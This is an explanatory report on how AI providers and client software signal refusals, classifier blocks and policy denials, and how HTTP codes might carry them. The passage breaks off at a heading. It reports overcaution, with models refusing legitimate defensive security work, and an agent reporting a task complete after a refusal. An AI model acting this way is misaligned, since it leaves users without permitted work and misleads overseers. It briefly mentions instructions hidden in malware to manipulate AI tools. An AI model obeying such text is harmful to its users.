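# Standard categories for AI refusals and blocks, and how software and reviewers act on them

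## Where AI refusals come from and why software needs to tell them apart

A refusal occurs when an AI service declines all or part of a request from a person or program. The most familiar example is a chatbot that writes "I can't help with that". In a commercial service, the chatbot's model is only one of several components that can stop a request. Others check the customer's account before the model runs, screen input and output text, and approve or block each action the model proposes. The components report their decisions in different ways, so the software that sent the request often cannot tell which one refused or why.

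A *guard layer* is any component that can stop a request, a response or an action. The *deciding layer* is the guard layer whose decision produced a given refusal. A *model refusal* is a refusal the model writes itself, usually as ordinary text. A *block* comes from outside the model's answer, from either a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a gateway (a server that passes traffic between a company's applications and its AI providers). A *denial* is a decision by a policy engine (a program that applies written rules) that an action the model proposed may not run.

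### Requests, responses and tool calls

Software reaches a model through an API (application programming interface). The program sends a request containing the conversation so far and receives a structured response, with the model's text in one field and facts about that text in others. One of those fields, the stop reason, records why the model stopped generating. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, lists seven stop reasons, including a finished answer, an answer that reached a length limit, and a refusal. Many applications stream responses, which means the server sends the text in pieces as the model produces it. If a streamed response stops early, the user may already have read part of the answer.

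A tool call is the model's request to run something, such as opening a file, executing a command or querying a database. The model only produces text. As Joshi explains in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a surrounding program called the harness runs the tool, sends the result back to the model and repeats the cycle until the work is done. The model and the harness together make an agent.

Suppose a security engineer finds an unfamiliar program on a company laptop. She gives the file to her AI agent and asks what the program does, which servers it contacts and how it survives a restart. Defenders and malware writers both ask these questions every day.

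*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how models respond to such work, using 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was therefore legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none of those about reading logs. The models date from 2024, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but Anthropic warns that its safety classifiers may still interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models.

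Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now tie malware analysis to verified access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* puts it in a tier called Defense Access, and OpenAI lists it under a tier called Daybreak Blue. A *false positive* is a refusal of a request that the policy allows, so whether a block counts as one can depend on the engineer's access. Blocking her file may be correct under the policy if she lacks that access, but it is a mistake if she has it. Anthropic tells approved users to expect some mistaken blocks from both the model and the classifiers.

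### One request through the stack

Before any model reads the engineer's request, the provider checks whether her account may use that model. This check relies more on identity and past traffic than on the request itself. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke access to the models it rates most capable in cybersecurity when a customer's traffic crosses certain thresholds. If the customer labels each end user with an identifier, OpenAI can revoke access for just one person. Otherwise it may revoke access for the whole organization, and the engineer's request could fail because of something a colleague sent last week. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page written for GPT-5 and mainly about biology, describes the lesser measures of sending warning emails and holding back streamed responses while OpenAI runs further checks.

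The input classifier comes next. It reads the prompt but need not block it. Microsoft lets customers of its Foundry platform choose, for a model, whether to only annotate risky content or also block it. A classifier can also lead to a change in the request. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, if a user may be trying to generate malware, the company can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The engineer would then get a more guarded reply and might wrongly attribute the caution to the model. When the classifier does block, the result can look very different from a chatbot's apology. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a case in which a question about how a worm steals access tokens returned a policy notice with links to Anthropic's rules and its verification program.

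If the request gets through, the model receives the whole conversation and the system prompt, and it can answer, decline, or do part of the job. Campbell and colleagues counted three types of refusal: flat denials, denials with an explanation or a deflection, and generic guidance that avoids actionable detail. Generic guidance is the hardest to spot because it reads like an answer. Adding context does not reliably reduce refusals. Prompts that stated the user's authorization were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest, and when the researchers removed those statements from the same tasks, the rate fell to 13.7%. An agent whose system prompt describes it as an authorized security tool may therefore refuse more often than one without that description.

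An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can cut it off. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal can arrive before any output or partway through, and advises developers to discard any text that came before it. Otherwise, an engineer could mistake half a malware report for a complete short one, and the missing half may explain how the program survives a restart.

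Many companies also route requests and responses through their own gateway. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes one that checks both with a separate safety model, Meta's Llama Guard. If the gateway blocks the request, the main model never runs, as Writer, an enterprise AI company, notes of its own version. Gateways can also rewrite data, according to TrueFoundry, which sells one. For example, a sample full of stolen card numbers might reach the model with the numbers removed.

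Now suppose the model answers and proposes to run the sample on an isolated machine. A policy engine checks this tool call before it runs. The engine in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, bases its decisions on the user's identity and the tool's inputs, and logs each one. AWS explains that once a customer attaches a policy to the gateway, the gateway blocks every tool call that no rule permits. Besides allowing or denying an action, a system can pause it for review. For agents that can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI advises pausing ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them. Microsoft also offers a check on what a tool returns to an agent. This check could easily be triggered here, because some of the returned text would come from the malware.

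### Four forms of the same "no"

Any of these layers can stop the engineer's work, but her agent receives something different depending on which one did.

| What the agent receives | Typical source | What simple software makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Polite text in a normal, finished response | The model | An answer |
| A successful response with no text in it | A provider's classifier, as at Anthropic | A glitch, so ask again |
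| An error, sometimes in the middle of a stream | An account check or a classifier, as at OpenAI | An outage, so wait and try later |
| A failed tool call | A policy engine | A broken tool, so find another way |

The form a refusal takes depends on the vendor as much as on the layer it comes from. One company may return a classifier's decision as a successful response, while another returns it as an error. A single vendor may also use several forms. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists a classifier stop, an error when the input fails validation, and ordinary text from the model. Software between the vendor and the caller can also rename the signal. The testing tool from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports Claude's "refusal" as "content_filter".

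### What goes wrong when software confuses them

A politely worded refusal does the most damage when no person reads it. A person sees the apology and rephrases the request, but an agent may store the apology as the result of the analysis step and continue. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent refused in this way could leave a compromised system exposed while reporting the task complete. They infer this from refusal rates in single exchanges and did not test agents, but the mechanism is simple enough to take seriously. Joshi's rule for every harness is that a refused reply must never appear as an answer.

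Software can also make the opposite mistake and retry a decision as if it were a fault. When Joshi fed a refusal from a scripted stand-in for a model to Crewroom, Joshi's own harness, Crewroom displayed a notice about an empty reply and sent the request again. One run of one private program is little evidence of how common the bug is, but it is an easy bug to write. Claude sometimes returns an empty response after a tool result because it has finished its turn, and a message asking it to continue can help then, but it usually won't help after a classifier refusal. Anthropic tells developers that resending the request to the same model usually brings another refusal, whereas a different Claude model can usually answer. Each failed retry still counts against the customer's rate limits. Customers can lose access to OpenAI's service for repeated suspicious traffic, so a retry loop there might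 turn one block into a suspension.

Operations teams watch for failures by charting error rates, but Anthropic returns refusals as successes, so they do not appear on those charts. Refused requests in a batch, a large set of requests that a customer submits together, are also marked as succeeded. A company that uses both Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore wrongly conclude from its dashboard that only OpenAI blocks anything.

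Misclassified refusals also waste reviewers' time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which concerns users who may be planning violence, describes staff who read flagged activity in context and decide whether it breaks the rules, needs closer review or can be dismissed. If the engineer's company fills a similar queue by searching its agents' output for "I can't", the queue will also collect messages like "I can't unpack this file because I have no tool for it", which is a capability failure that a safety reviewer doesn't need to see. Campbell and colleagues used a detector of roughly this kind, which matched statements of inability along with policy references and misuse warnings. They describe a human validation of it, and a research total can tolerate some errors, but in a review queue somebody has to read each misfiled item.

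### The four questions a category must answer

To prevent these mistakes, the software and the reviewer need to be able to tell from a refusal category who decided, under which rule, how certain or severe the finding was, and what the caller can do next.

What the engineer should do about a refusal depends on which layer made it. If the model declined, she can reword the prompt. If the provider's classifier did, she may need verified access, and if her own company's policy engine did, a colleague can help. Guessing which layer refused is unreliable. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found that the share of refusals credited to a guardrail that it actually caused could be any of the three figures in the title. The agent also needs to know which layer refused. Joshi argues that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds, and that the refusal text should identify the layer that refused, but leaves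 open whether models then stop trying.

Naming the rule is harder than it looks, partly because people easily mistake a list of codes for a taxonomy. A list of codes is a set of fixed strings that a program can compare, such as Anthropic's "cyber" and "bio". A taxonomy defines what each category covers and how the categories relate. Anthropic's list includes those two subject areas and a code for prompts that ask the model to write out its internal reasoning, a request that could come up in a conversation about any subject.

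Even a well-made taxonomy does not settle what is allowed. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available classifier, notes that a taxonomy labels data but does not set a decision boundary, and that a category such as cyber abuse contains both harmful and legitimate use. The engineer's request and a criminal's would both get the label "cyber". She can see from it what subject triggered the classifier, but she has to guess which rule her request broke.

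Policy engines can record equally vague reasons for refusals. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) describes a gate that checks an agent's actions against the permissions its host program granted and against a narrower "ticket" that selects among them. The gate records the same raw reason whether the host never granted a permission or the ticket left it out. The researchers had to recompute the cause of each of 1,473 refusals, and attributed 798 to the host's limits and 675 to the ticket's rules. Only the refusals caused by the host's limits would require someone to grant a new permission, since the host had already granted the permissions involved in the others.

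A classifier's confidence is separate from the severity of what it flags. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation, while its *Safety checks* page states that OpenAI blocks individual users only for violations it identifies with high confidence. If a log records both as "blocked", reviewers can't distinguish an engineer who waited a few seconds from a user who lost access. Anthropic's billing rules give a rough hint of its confidence. As of September 2026, it charges for certain refusals even when the model produced no output, in categories where it measures few false positives, which include biology but not cybersecurity.

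*Triage* means sorting refusals by what should happen next (retry, change, escalate, review or stop), and it depends on the last of the four questions. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reproduces a block from Anthropic's coding agent that lists several options in a paragraph of prose: apply to the verification program, edit the message or start a new session, or switch to another model. A person can read the paragraph and choose, but an agent working overnight would need the same options as data. If the engineer thinks the block was a mistake, she also needs a good record of it. OpenAI asks customers who report a mistaken block for the exact safety message, the model, the time and, where available, the request's ID, and her agent can supply these only if it kept them.

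## The refusal signals that AI providers return today

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all return machine-readable refusal signals, but the fields, codes and amount of detail differ. Anthropic reports the subject of the rule behind a refusal most directly. Microsoft reports severity, and Amazon can report which of the customer's own rules applied. OpenAI spreads its signals over several fields and error codes, some of which concern the request and some the account.

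### Anthropic's stop reason and categories

A classifier refusal from Claude has HTTP status code 200, the ordinary code for a successful request. The response gives "refusal" as its stop reason and includes a `stop_details` object, which holds a category for software to read and an explanation for people. Anthropic documents five categories and also allows null, meaning empty.

| Category | What the request might involve | Rule behind it | First documented |
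|---|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | Cyber harm, such as writing malware or exploits | Usage policy | May 28, 2026 |
| "bio" | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Usage policy | May 28, 2026 |
| "reasoning_extraction" | Having the model write out its internal reasoning | Terms of service | June 9, 2026 |
| "frontier_llm" | Developing a competing AI model | Commercial terms | By about June 11, 2026 |
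| "general_harms" | Any other area of the usage policy | Usage policy | Later in 2026 |
| null | No named category | Not stated | May 28, 2026 |

Two of these categories have little to do with public safety. The "frontier_llm" category enforces a commercial restriction, and the terms behind "reasoning_extraction" forbid customers from reverse engineering the model or duplicating its outputs. A safety reviewer has reason to look at a "bio" refusal, but a "reasoning_extraction" refusal is more likely to need a developer to reword the prompt.

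Anthropic's examples of prompts that cause "reasoning_extraction" refusals include requests for a reasoning field in structured output or for a running log of the model's thinking. Such a request can be in a system prompt or a tool's description, where the user never sees it. Suppose the engineer's agent asks Claude for a full log of its reasoning before each step, so that auditors can follow the work. Claude's API might refuse her request because of that instruction. Without the category, she would naturally blame the malware, but with it she knows to check the prompt rather than the file.

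Any program that reads the category needs a separate branch for null. Anthropic describes null as a permanent value for refusals that fit no named category, so developers shouldn't expect a later release to replace it. The line between null and "general_harms" is unclear, since both cover refusals outside the four specific areas. Anthropic advises developers to detect a refusal from the stop reason or the `type` field in `stop_details`, and to use the category only afterwards.

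The explanation is for display only, and Anthropic warns that its text may change, as it appears to have done already. On June 9, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's site, showed an explanation about "restrictions on violative cyber content", the phrase in the title of Helton's post. The example in Anthropic's current documentation instead attributes the refusal to possible "cyber harm". A program that searched for the older phrase would miss the newer one.

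If a classifier stops the engineer's request, her agent receives the word "cyber" and probably a sentence of explanation. The response doesn't include a score or rule number, or identify the passage that triggered the classifier, which could be her question, text from the malware or something from an hour earlier. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or to clear the history, before continuing on the same model. In a long session, an agent that can't find the turn may have to clear everything, including its earlier analysis.

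She can at least tell from an empty or partial response when the classifier acted, but that is only weak evidence of what triggered it. In a stream, the stop reason and its details arrive near the end, in an event that updates the message, so her software can't detect at the start that the answer will be cut off.

### How the category list grew during 2026

Anthropic introduced the "refusal" stop reason with the Claude 4 models in May 2025, before it added categories. According to *Handling stop reasons*, an older version of Anthropic's developer guide, only Claude Opus 4.7 (released in April 2026) and later models returned `stop_details`. For most of the first year, software could therefore detect that a classifier had refused, but not on what subject. According to the current guide, every model returns `stop_details`.

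Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show that the company publicly documented the field on May 28, with the values "cyber", "bio" and null. Anthropic said the field lets applications route different classes of refusal to the right next step. It added "reasoning_extraction" on June 9, when it launched Claude Fable 5.

The dates of the other two categories are less certain. The three categories that Bricken and colleagues listed on June 9 did not include "frontier_llm". It appears in Spokes Wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), a set of third-party notes dated June 11, so Anthropic probably added it within days. Those notes don't include "general_harms", which suggests that Anthropic added it later. The list grew from two named categories to five in less than six months.

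A program written in May to accept only "cyber", "bio" and null would have received three unknown values by autumn. The risk is greatest in languages where developers declare the permitted values in advance. Anthropic's Ruby library declares the category as a fixed set of values or null. A cautious developer would have the client treat an unfamiliar category as a refusal on an unknown subject and record the original string.

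The category descriptions changed too. In June, Bricken and colleagues described "bio" as covering biology and life-sciences content, including lab methods and molecular mechanisms. They also wrote that Fable 5 would fall back to an older model on every topic related to biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic now defines "bio" by whether a request could enable biological harm, and acknowledges that beneficial work can also trigger it. Anthropic may have narrowed the classifier or only reworded its description. A hospital that counted fewer "bio" refusals in October than in June couldn't tell from the code alone whether its staff had changed their questions or Anthropic had changed the category.

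### The refusals that Anthropic's stop reason misses

The stop reason covers only classifier refusals. A request that fails an input check, including a copyright check, returns an error with status code 400, the code for a faulty request. The model's own refusals appear as ordinary text, according to Anthropic's guide.

Code 400 is a poor sign of a policy decision because Claude's API also uses it for many ordinary mistakes, such as sending a setting that a newer model no longer supports. Since October 20, 2026, an organization's administrator has also been able to turn off web fetch, the tool that lets Claude read web pages. A request that includes the tool then fails with a 400, according to Anthropic. The engineer's agent could therefore get the same code for a bug, a copyright check or an administrator's decision, and would have to read the error message to tell which.

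Anthropic's writers disagree about whether the model's own refusals also produce the "refusal" stop reason. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they do, but the guide lists them as ordinary text. The guide is the better authority because Anthropic has updated it for models released after June. Developers should therefore assume that some of Claude's own refusals will arrive as normal, finished answers.

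The disagreement may reflect a change in progress. In 2025, Anthropic planned to extend the "refusal" stop reason to all types of refusal, and it now says it is still making this change. Once complete, the change would let software catch more refusals with a single check. But developers can currently infer from this stop reason that a classifier probably acted. They could no longer do so if the model's own refusals returned it too, so Anthropic would need another field to show whether the classifier or the model refused.

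Anthropic's products also signal refusals differently from one another. In Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers, a refused turn can end with the stop reason "end_turn", the value for a finished answer. Anthropic tells developers to check for "refusal" in both the stop reason and `stop_details`. The second check can also miss a refusal, because `stop_details` can be null on a refused turn.

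A successful response can also contain a refusal. If the developer has asked for automatic fallback and a second model answers after a refusal, the final stop reason describes the second model's answer. The original refusal stays in a content block that names both models and the refusal category, so a company that counts refusals only by the final stop reason would miss it. Later turns may go straight to the second model, and they have no such block because no classifier refused them.

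### OpenAI's refusal part, content filter and error codes

OpenAI's Responses API returns an object with a status and a list of outputs. A message in that list can contain text parts and refusal parts. A refusal part contains the model's explanation for declining. OpenAI began marking refusals separately in 2024 with Structured Outputs, which makes a model's answer follow a format set by the developer. A refusal would not fit that format, so it needed a separate place.

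The refusal part solves a problem that Anthropic's guide leaves open. It marks the model's own refusal, so software doesn't have to search for phrases like "I can't". If the model uses it to decline to analyze the engineer's file, her agent can detect immediately that it has no analysis. The agent still doesn't get the policy area, because the explanation is free text with no category. A model can also decline in an ordinary text part, so a missing refusal part doesn't prove that the model did the work.

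If generation stops early, the response has the status "incomplete", and the `incomplete_details` field gives the reason. The possible reasons are an output limit, a message limit, a content filter, and "steered", which means that the developer redirected the response while it was running. All of these are routine except the content filter. A program that asks the model to continue after every incomplete response would also do so after the content filter stopped one. The value "content_filter" doesn't identify the subject that triggered the filter.

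A failed response has an error object instead. OpenAI's API reference page *Cancel a response* lists 18 possible codes for this object, including "server_error", "rate_limit_exceeded" and "invalid_prompt". The first two describe faults or limits that may be temporary. The name "invalid_prompt" alone doesn't show whether the prompt was malformed or broke a policy.

The `access_programs` field in the Response object would help the engineer more than any of these codes. It records whether the response used standard access or one of the two Daybreak tiers for verified security work. Her company may believe it has Daybreak Blue access while her agent sends requests from a project that OpenAI never approved. If her agent saves this field from its normal responses, she can catch this mistake before she disputes a refusal.

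OpenAI also has signals for an agent's actions, rather than its user's requests. When a model operates a computer through screenshots and clicks, its proposed action can include pending safety checks, each with an identifier and sometimes a code and a message. The agent can continue if the developer's software acknowledges the checks in its next request.

Safety alerts cover more serious agent behavior. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists four types: possibly unintended data transfer, data access or destructive activity, and "other". Each alert includes the request and response IDs, so it is easy to match with a log. Its written reason comes from the alert type, so the text probably adds little information. According to OpenAI, the `request_paused` field records whether the system managed to register a block on the request, but does not confirm that the response stopped running.

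### The two meanings of "cyber_policy"

The error code the engineer is most likely to see is "cyber_policy", and its meaning depends on the customer. For most organizations, it means that earlier traffic caused a temporary loss of access, so the request that received the error may be harmless.

Some organizations have zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not keep the content of their requests. OpenAI applies the same thresholds to them but also acts on single requests, presumably because it can't review stored traffic later. A single request that looks suspicious can return "cyber_policy", sometimes in the middle of a stream. For these customers, the code can mean that OpenAI stopped one request or that it suspended a user or the whole organization.

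An agent would need to react differently in each case. If OpenAI stopped only the question about how the malware survives a restart, the agent could continue with the rest of the report. If OpenAI suspended the organization, every later request to that model would fail, and a person should contact support. The agent could send a harmless request as a test, but a classifier could block it by mistake, and repeated attempts after a suspension are a bad idea. A second field for the scope of the decision (request, user or organization) would remove the ambiguity.

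`safety_identifier` is the end-user label that can limit a suspension to one person. It can hold up to 128 characters, and OpenAI advises customers to fill it with a hashed email address or internal ID, a code that doesn't reveal the original. In cybersecurity cases, human review and warnings come before a single user is suspended. Labels don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so software that sends one with text requests must send it again with image requests.

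The length of a suspension depends on the policy area. The cybersecurity page refers to a seven-day period and lets customers appeal to have access restored sooner. For biology and chemistry, where OpenAI's checks began with GPT-5, a user blocked for a high-confidence violation receives an "identifier blocked" error on all later GPT-5 requests. OpenAI states that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. An organization that repeatedly crosses high-risk thresholds first gets an error and a warning email. If the traffic continues, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organization's access to the model. Neither error name includes a duration, so software can't distinguish a week-long suspension from a permanent one without a rule copied from the documentation.

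OpenAI's general guide, *Error codes*, covers authentication, billing, rate limits and server faults, but does not list "cyber_policy". An error handler written from that guide alone would probably treat "cyber_policy" as an unknown error, and many programs retry unknown errors.

Anthropic added a similar way to identify end users in October 2026, but it reports suspensions separately from refusals. An organization can create a profile for each of its customers, and a safety enforcement action can then apply to one profile instead of the whole organization. Anthropic records restrictions and bans in the profile's `enforcement_status` and `enforcement_actions` fields, and can notify the organization when one starts or ends. A support team can therefore check whether a user is suspended without sending a test request.

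### Google's block reasons and finish reasons

Google's Gemini API reports blocked prompts and blocked answers in different places. As of 2025, a blocked prompt produced a `blockReason` inside `promptFeedback`, and the response contained no candidates (Google's term for answers). If Google stopped an answer, the reason appeared in the candidate's `finishReason`. The caller could therefore tell whether Google had blocked the input or the output, which Anthropic's signal shows only indirectly.

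The values in these fields answer several different questions:

- SAFETY means that the content triggered a harm filter. Ratings elsewhere in the response may name the harm category and its probability.
- BLOCKLIST means that the text contained a term from a list of forbidden terms.
- PROHIBITED_CONTENT marks content that Google does not permit, which customers generally can't allow by adjusting the safety settings.
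- SPII stands for sensitive personally identifiable information and appears as a finish reason.
- MODEL_ARMOR refers to Model Armor, a separate screening service that customers of Google Cloud can configure.
- OTHER gives no specific reason.

MODEL_ARMOR identifies the component that made the decision, SPII the type of content, and BLOCKLIST the detection method. Because the field mixes these kinds of information, a program can't consistently read it as either the deciding layer or the policy area. For instance, if Model Armor blocks the engineer's file because it contains stolen card numbers, the top-level value identifies the service but not the personal data.

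Her question about malware would fit this scheme badly. Google's adjustable harm categories in 2025 covered harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and, on some models, threats to elections. A filter could plausibly place malware under dangerous content and return SAFETY, but the same label covers requests about weapons or self-harm, so her security team couldn't count blocked malware requests without reading the prompts. If the field contained OTHER, she wouldn't know whether the file's subject had anything to do with the block.

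### Content filters on Azure and guardrails on Amazon Bedrock

Microsoft and Amazon sell access to models from several developers and add their own filters, so either the cloud company's filter or the model can refuse a request that the other would accept.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, reports the most about severity. As of 2025, its standard filters for OpenAI models covered hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Each category had a severity of safe, low, medium or high, plus a field that recorded whether the filter blocked the content. Reviewers could see both, which is useful because customers choose the severity at which a filter blocks, and one company might allow medium-severity content that another blocks.

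Azure used the name "content_filter" for both blocked prompts and blocked answers. A blocked prompt returned an error with status code 400, while a blocked answer returned a successful response with "content_filter" as the finish reason. Software that checked only for errors would miss the blocked answers. If the filtering system was unavailable, the request could finish unfiltered, and the results contained an error where the severity ratings would normally be. Programs should not record such a response as safe.

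None of those four categories covered malware, so the engineer's question would probably pass the standard filters, and any refusal would come from the model. Another Azure filter looks for attempts to manipulate the model, including instructions hidden in documents. It might still stop her, because malware can contain text written to confuse an AI tool. The results would then show an attack on the model, with no severity level. A reviewer who saw only that label might suspect the engineer, even though the malware's author wrote the text.

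Amazon Bedrock offers Guardrails, a set of filters that each customer configures. As of 2025, a block in Bedrock's main conversation API produced the stop reason "guardrail_intervened". Only callers who turned on tracing received *assessments*, which recorded which filters matched. The assessments covered topics the customer had forbidden, harmful content, particular words, sensitive information, and answers that strayed from their source material. They listed findings about the input and output separately.

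If the engineer's company had forbidden a topic called "malware development", the assessment would include that name. This identifies the rule more exactly than any of the other four schemes does, because her own company wrote the rule and a colleague can change it. But the name has no fixed meaning outside her company. Another company might use it for a broader ban, or call the same ban "offensive security".

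Bedrock's built-in content filters reported how confident the classifier was that text belonged to a category such as misconduct, whereas Azure reported how serious the content was. A dashboard that put both ratings in one "risk level" column would give an obvious case of minor misconduct the same "high" as a serious threat of violence.

Bedrock also let customers write the message that replaced a blocked prompt or answer. Customers could include instructions to help the person reading it. But the message appeared where the model's answer would have been, so software that didn't check the stop reason first could save "Please contact the security team" as the result of the malware analysis.

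A separate Bedrock call applies a guardrail to text without running a model. It reported an intervention both when the guardrail blocked text and when it only masked personal data. Counting every intervention as a refusal would therefore overcount refusals by including requests that went through with personal data masked.

### What each signal preserves

The table compares the signals as software receives them, without help from documentation or a support team.

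| Signal | Deciding layer | Policy area | Severity or confidence | Input or output | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: "refusal" | Probably a classifier | Five categories or null | No | Only the timing | A model to try, in some fallback cases |
| OpenAI: refusal part | The model | Free text only | No | No | Free text only |
| OpenAI: "content_filter" | An unnamed filter | No | No | Probably output | No |
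| OpenAI: "cyber_policy" | Account check or request classifier | Cybersecurity | No | No | No |
| Google: block and finish reasons | Only for some values | Broad, for some values | Probability, for some harms | Yes | No |
| Azure: "content_filter" | Azure's filter | Harm categories | Severity, for the main categories | Yes | No |
| Bedrock: "guardrail_intervened" | The customer's guardrail | Harm categories and the customer's own topics | Confidence, for content filters | Yes, with tracing | Only in the customer's message |

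The last column, which covers next steps, has the fewest entries. Anthropic comes closest to returning a next step that software can follow. Its `recommended_model` field names a model to use for a retry, but only when the developer had requested fallback and the API skipped the attempt, for example because the fallback model was too busy. The other providers describe the next step in documentation or free text, or leave the developer to decide.

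The engineer's question could produce "cyber" from Anthropic, "cyber_policy" from OpenAI, SAFETY from Google, an attack warning from Azure and "malware development" from Bedrock. A company that uses all five might translate these into one internal category called "cybersecurity". That category would group together a classifier's decision about one request, a suspension of the whole organization and a rule that the company wrote itself. It would also miss the Google block unless somebody read the prompt and recognized the subject. Keeping each provider's original code next to the internal category would at least let a reviewer correct a bad translation.

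### What client software does with the signals

A provider's signal is useful only if the software that receives it checks the right field. Zed, a code editor with built-in access to several AI models, added handling for Claude's "refusal" stop reason in its release of May 23, 2025, soon after the Claude 4 models appeared (Zed, 2025). Four months later, a Gemini user's prompt could still be blocked without the editor showing anything.

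Zed looked for a finish reason among Gemini's candidates, but Google puts the reason for a blocked prompt in a separate feedback object, which Zed did not check for a block. *language_models*, a September 2025 patch by Bowers, added that check in 18 lines. The new code looks for a block reason first, treats any it finds as a refusal, and ends the response with an error message visible to the user.

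The patch lists SAFETY, OTHER, BLOCKLIST, PROHIBITED_CONTENT and IMAGE_SAFETY. If Google sends any other value, such as MODEL_ARMOR, Zed logs the unexpected string and still reports a refusal, so a new code from Google can't bring back the silent failure. The same approach would have protected Anthropic's customers as the list of categories grew.

But Zed converts all five listed values into the same refusal, and the patch logs only unexpected values. The patch fixed the urgent problem, which was that users got no feedback, but the parts of the editor that receive the refusal no longer have the specific reason Google supplied. They therefore can't suggest that a user remove a forbidden term from the prompt or leave out an image that caused the block.

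Other client software preserves more detail about why a response stopped. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has separate stop reasons for content that a safety mechanism filtered, for a guardrail that stopped generation and for a classifier that intervened during streaming. These correspond roughly to different guard layers, so an agent built with Strands could report a guardrail block to the company's administrator and send a request that a classifier refused to another model. But the toolkit depends on the provider's signal, so if Claude declines in ordinary text, Strands would presumably report a normal end of turn.

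*llm-anthropic 0.28* (Willison, 2026), a release of a library that gives a command-line tool access to Claude, takes a different approach. It adds an exception called `ClaudeRefusal`, which interrupts a program unless the developer has written code to handle it. Anthropic returns a refusal as a successful response, and the library turns that response back into something close to an error. A program can no longer mistake the empty content for an answer, but a job that processes a thousand files may stop at the first refusal if its author forgot to catch the exception.

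## What HTTP and email error codes offer for reporting a refusal

Web and mail servers had to report refusals long before AI services did, and many of the same problems came up. HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages and API calls, gives every response a short numeric code and lets the server explain further in the body. Email has a three-part code that a program can partly interpret even if it has no rule for that exact code.

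### How clients read an HTTP status code

An HTTP status code has three digits, and the first gives its class. *HTTP Semantics*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines five classes. A code starting with 1 reports progress before the final response, 2 means success, 3 means the client should look elsewhere, 4 means the client appears to have made a mistake, and 5 means the server failed.

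An HTTP client doesn't have to recognize every status code, but it must recognize the code's class, which the first digit indicates. It must treat an unfamiliar code such as 471 as 400, the general code for that class. A vendor can therefore invent a code without breaking older software, but that software will use only the first digit.

A status code also applies to a single request unless its definition gives it a wider scope, and the IETF warns that some clients won't apply a wider scope consistently. If OpenAI suspends the engineer's whole organization, her agent can't determine from the failed request's status code that the next request will fail too.

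### Five candidates for a refusal

The IETF's main HTTP standard defines status codes 400, 403 and 422. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) added 429, and *An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles* (Bray, 2016) added 451.

| Code | Meaning | Advice on retrying | Fit for a refused prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Bad Request | The server can't or won't process an apparent client mistake, such as malformed syntax | None specific to this code | Loose, because ordinary bugs return it too |
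| 403 Forbidden | The server understood the request but refuses it | Don't repeat automatically with the same credentials | Closest |
| 422 Unprocessable Content | The syntax is correct but the server can't process the instructions | None specific to this code | Poor |
| 429 Too Many Requests | The user sent too many requests in a given time | Wait, for a period the server may state | Rate limits only |
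| 451 Unavailable For Legal Reasons | The server denies access because of a legal demand | None | Legal demands only |

A provider that blocks the engineer's malware question because she lacks verified access could reasonably return a 403. If a request included credentials, a 403 means that they were insufficient, and the client may try again with different ones. But the IETF also allows servers to return a 403 for reasons unrelated to credentials, so an agent that receives one without an explanation can't tell whether to apply for access or reword the question.

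HTTP code 422 is a poor fit for a refusal, though a developer might choose it because a prompt is a set of instructions. The IETF's example of a 422 error is a document with correct syntax whose instructions contain errors. The engineer's question makes sense, and the provider could answer it but chooses not to.

Using 429 for a policy refusal would do more harm. Clients usually respond to a 429 by waiting and resending the request, but waiting doesn't change whether the policy allows a question about malware.

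Bray reserved 451 for legal demands, so an AI company's own usage policy doesn't qualify. The code might fit if a government ordered a provider to withhold a model from a country. Its most useful feature for AI services is a link labeled "blocked-by", which identifies the organization that carries out the block. This may be an internet provider between the user and the website. Bray put the identity of whoever ordered the block in the response body's explanation, along with the law involved and the people it affects. An AI gateway also needs to distinguish the two parties, since it may enforce a rule that another department wrote.

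Groups such as Article 19 also wanted a separate code so that they could search the web for 451 responses and catalogue censorship, according to Elektor's *Error 451*. Bray notes that some authorities may demand secrecy about the block itself, so any such catalogue could be incomplete.

Another code, 511, means that an intermediary on the network answered instead of the site the software contacted. Nottingham and Fielding created it for networks that show a login page before they allow access, such as those in many hotels. Without the code, a program that asked for a file could mistake the login page for the file. A company's AI gateway can cause the same confusion when it returns a refusal that looks like the model's answer.

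Several HTTP codes come with a header, a labeled line before the body, that gives the client a next step. A 401 must specify how to authenticate, a 405 must list the methods the server allows, and a 429 may include a `Retry-After` time. The standard defines no such header for 403. The IETF asks servers to explain any 4xx error and indicate whether it is temporary or permanent, but the explanation can be ordinary prose, and a program needs something more structured.

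### Problem Details

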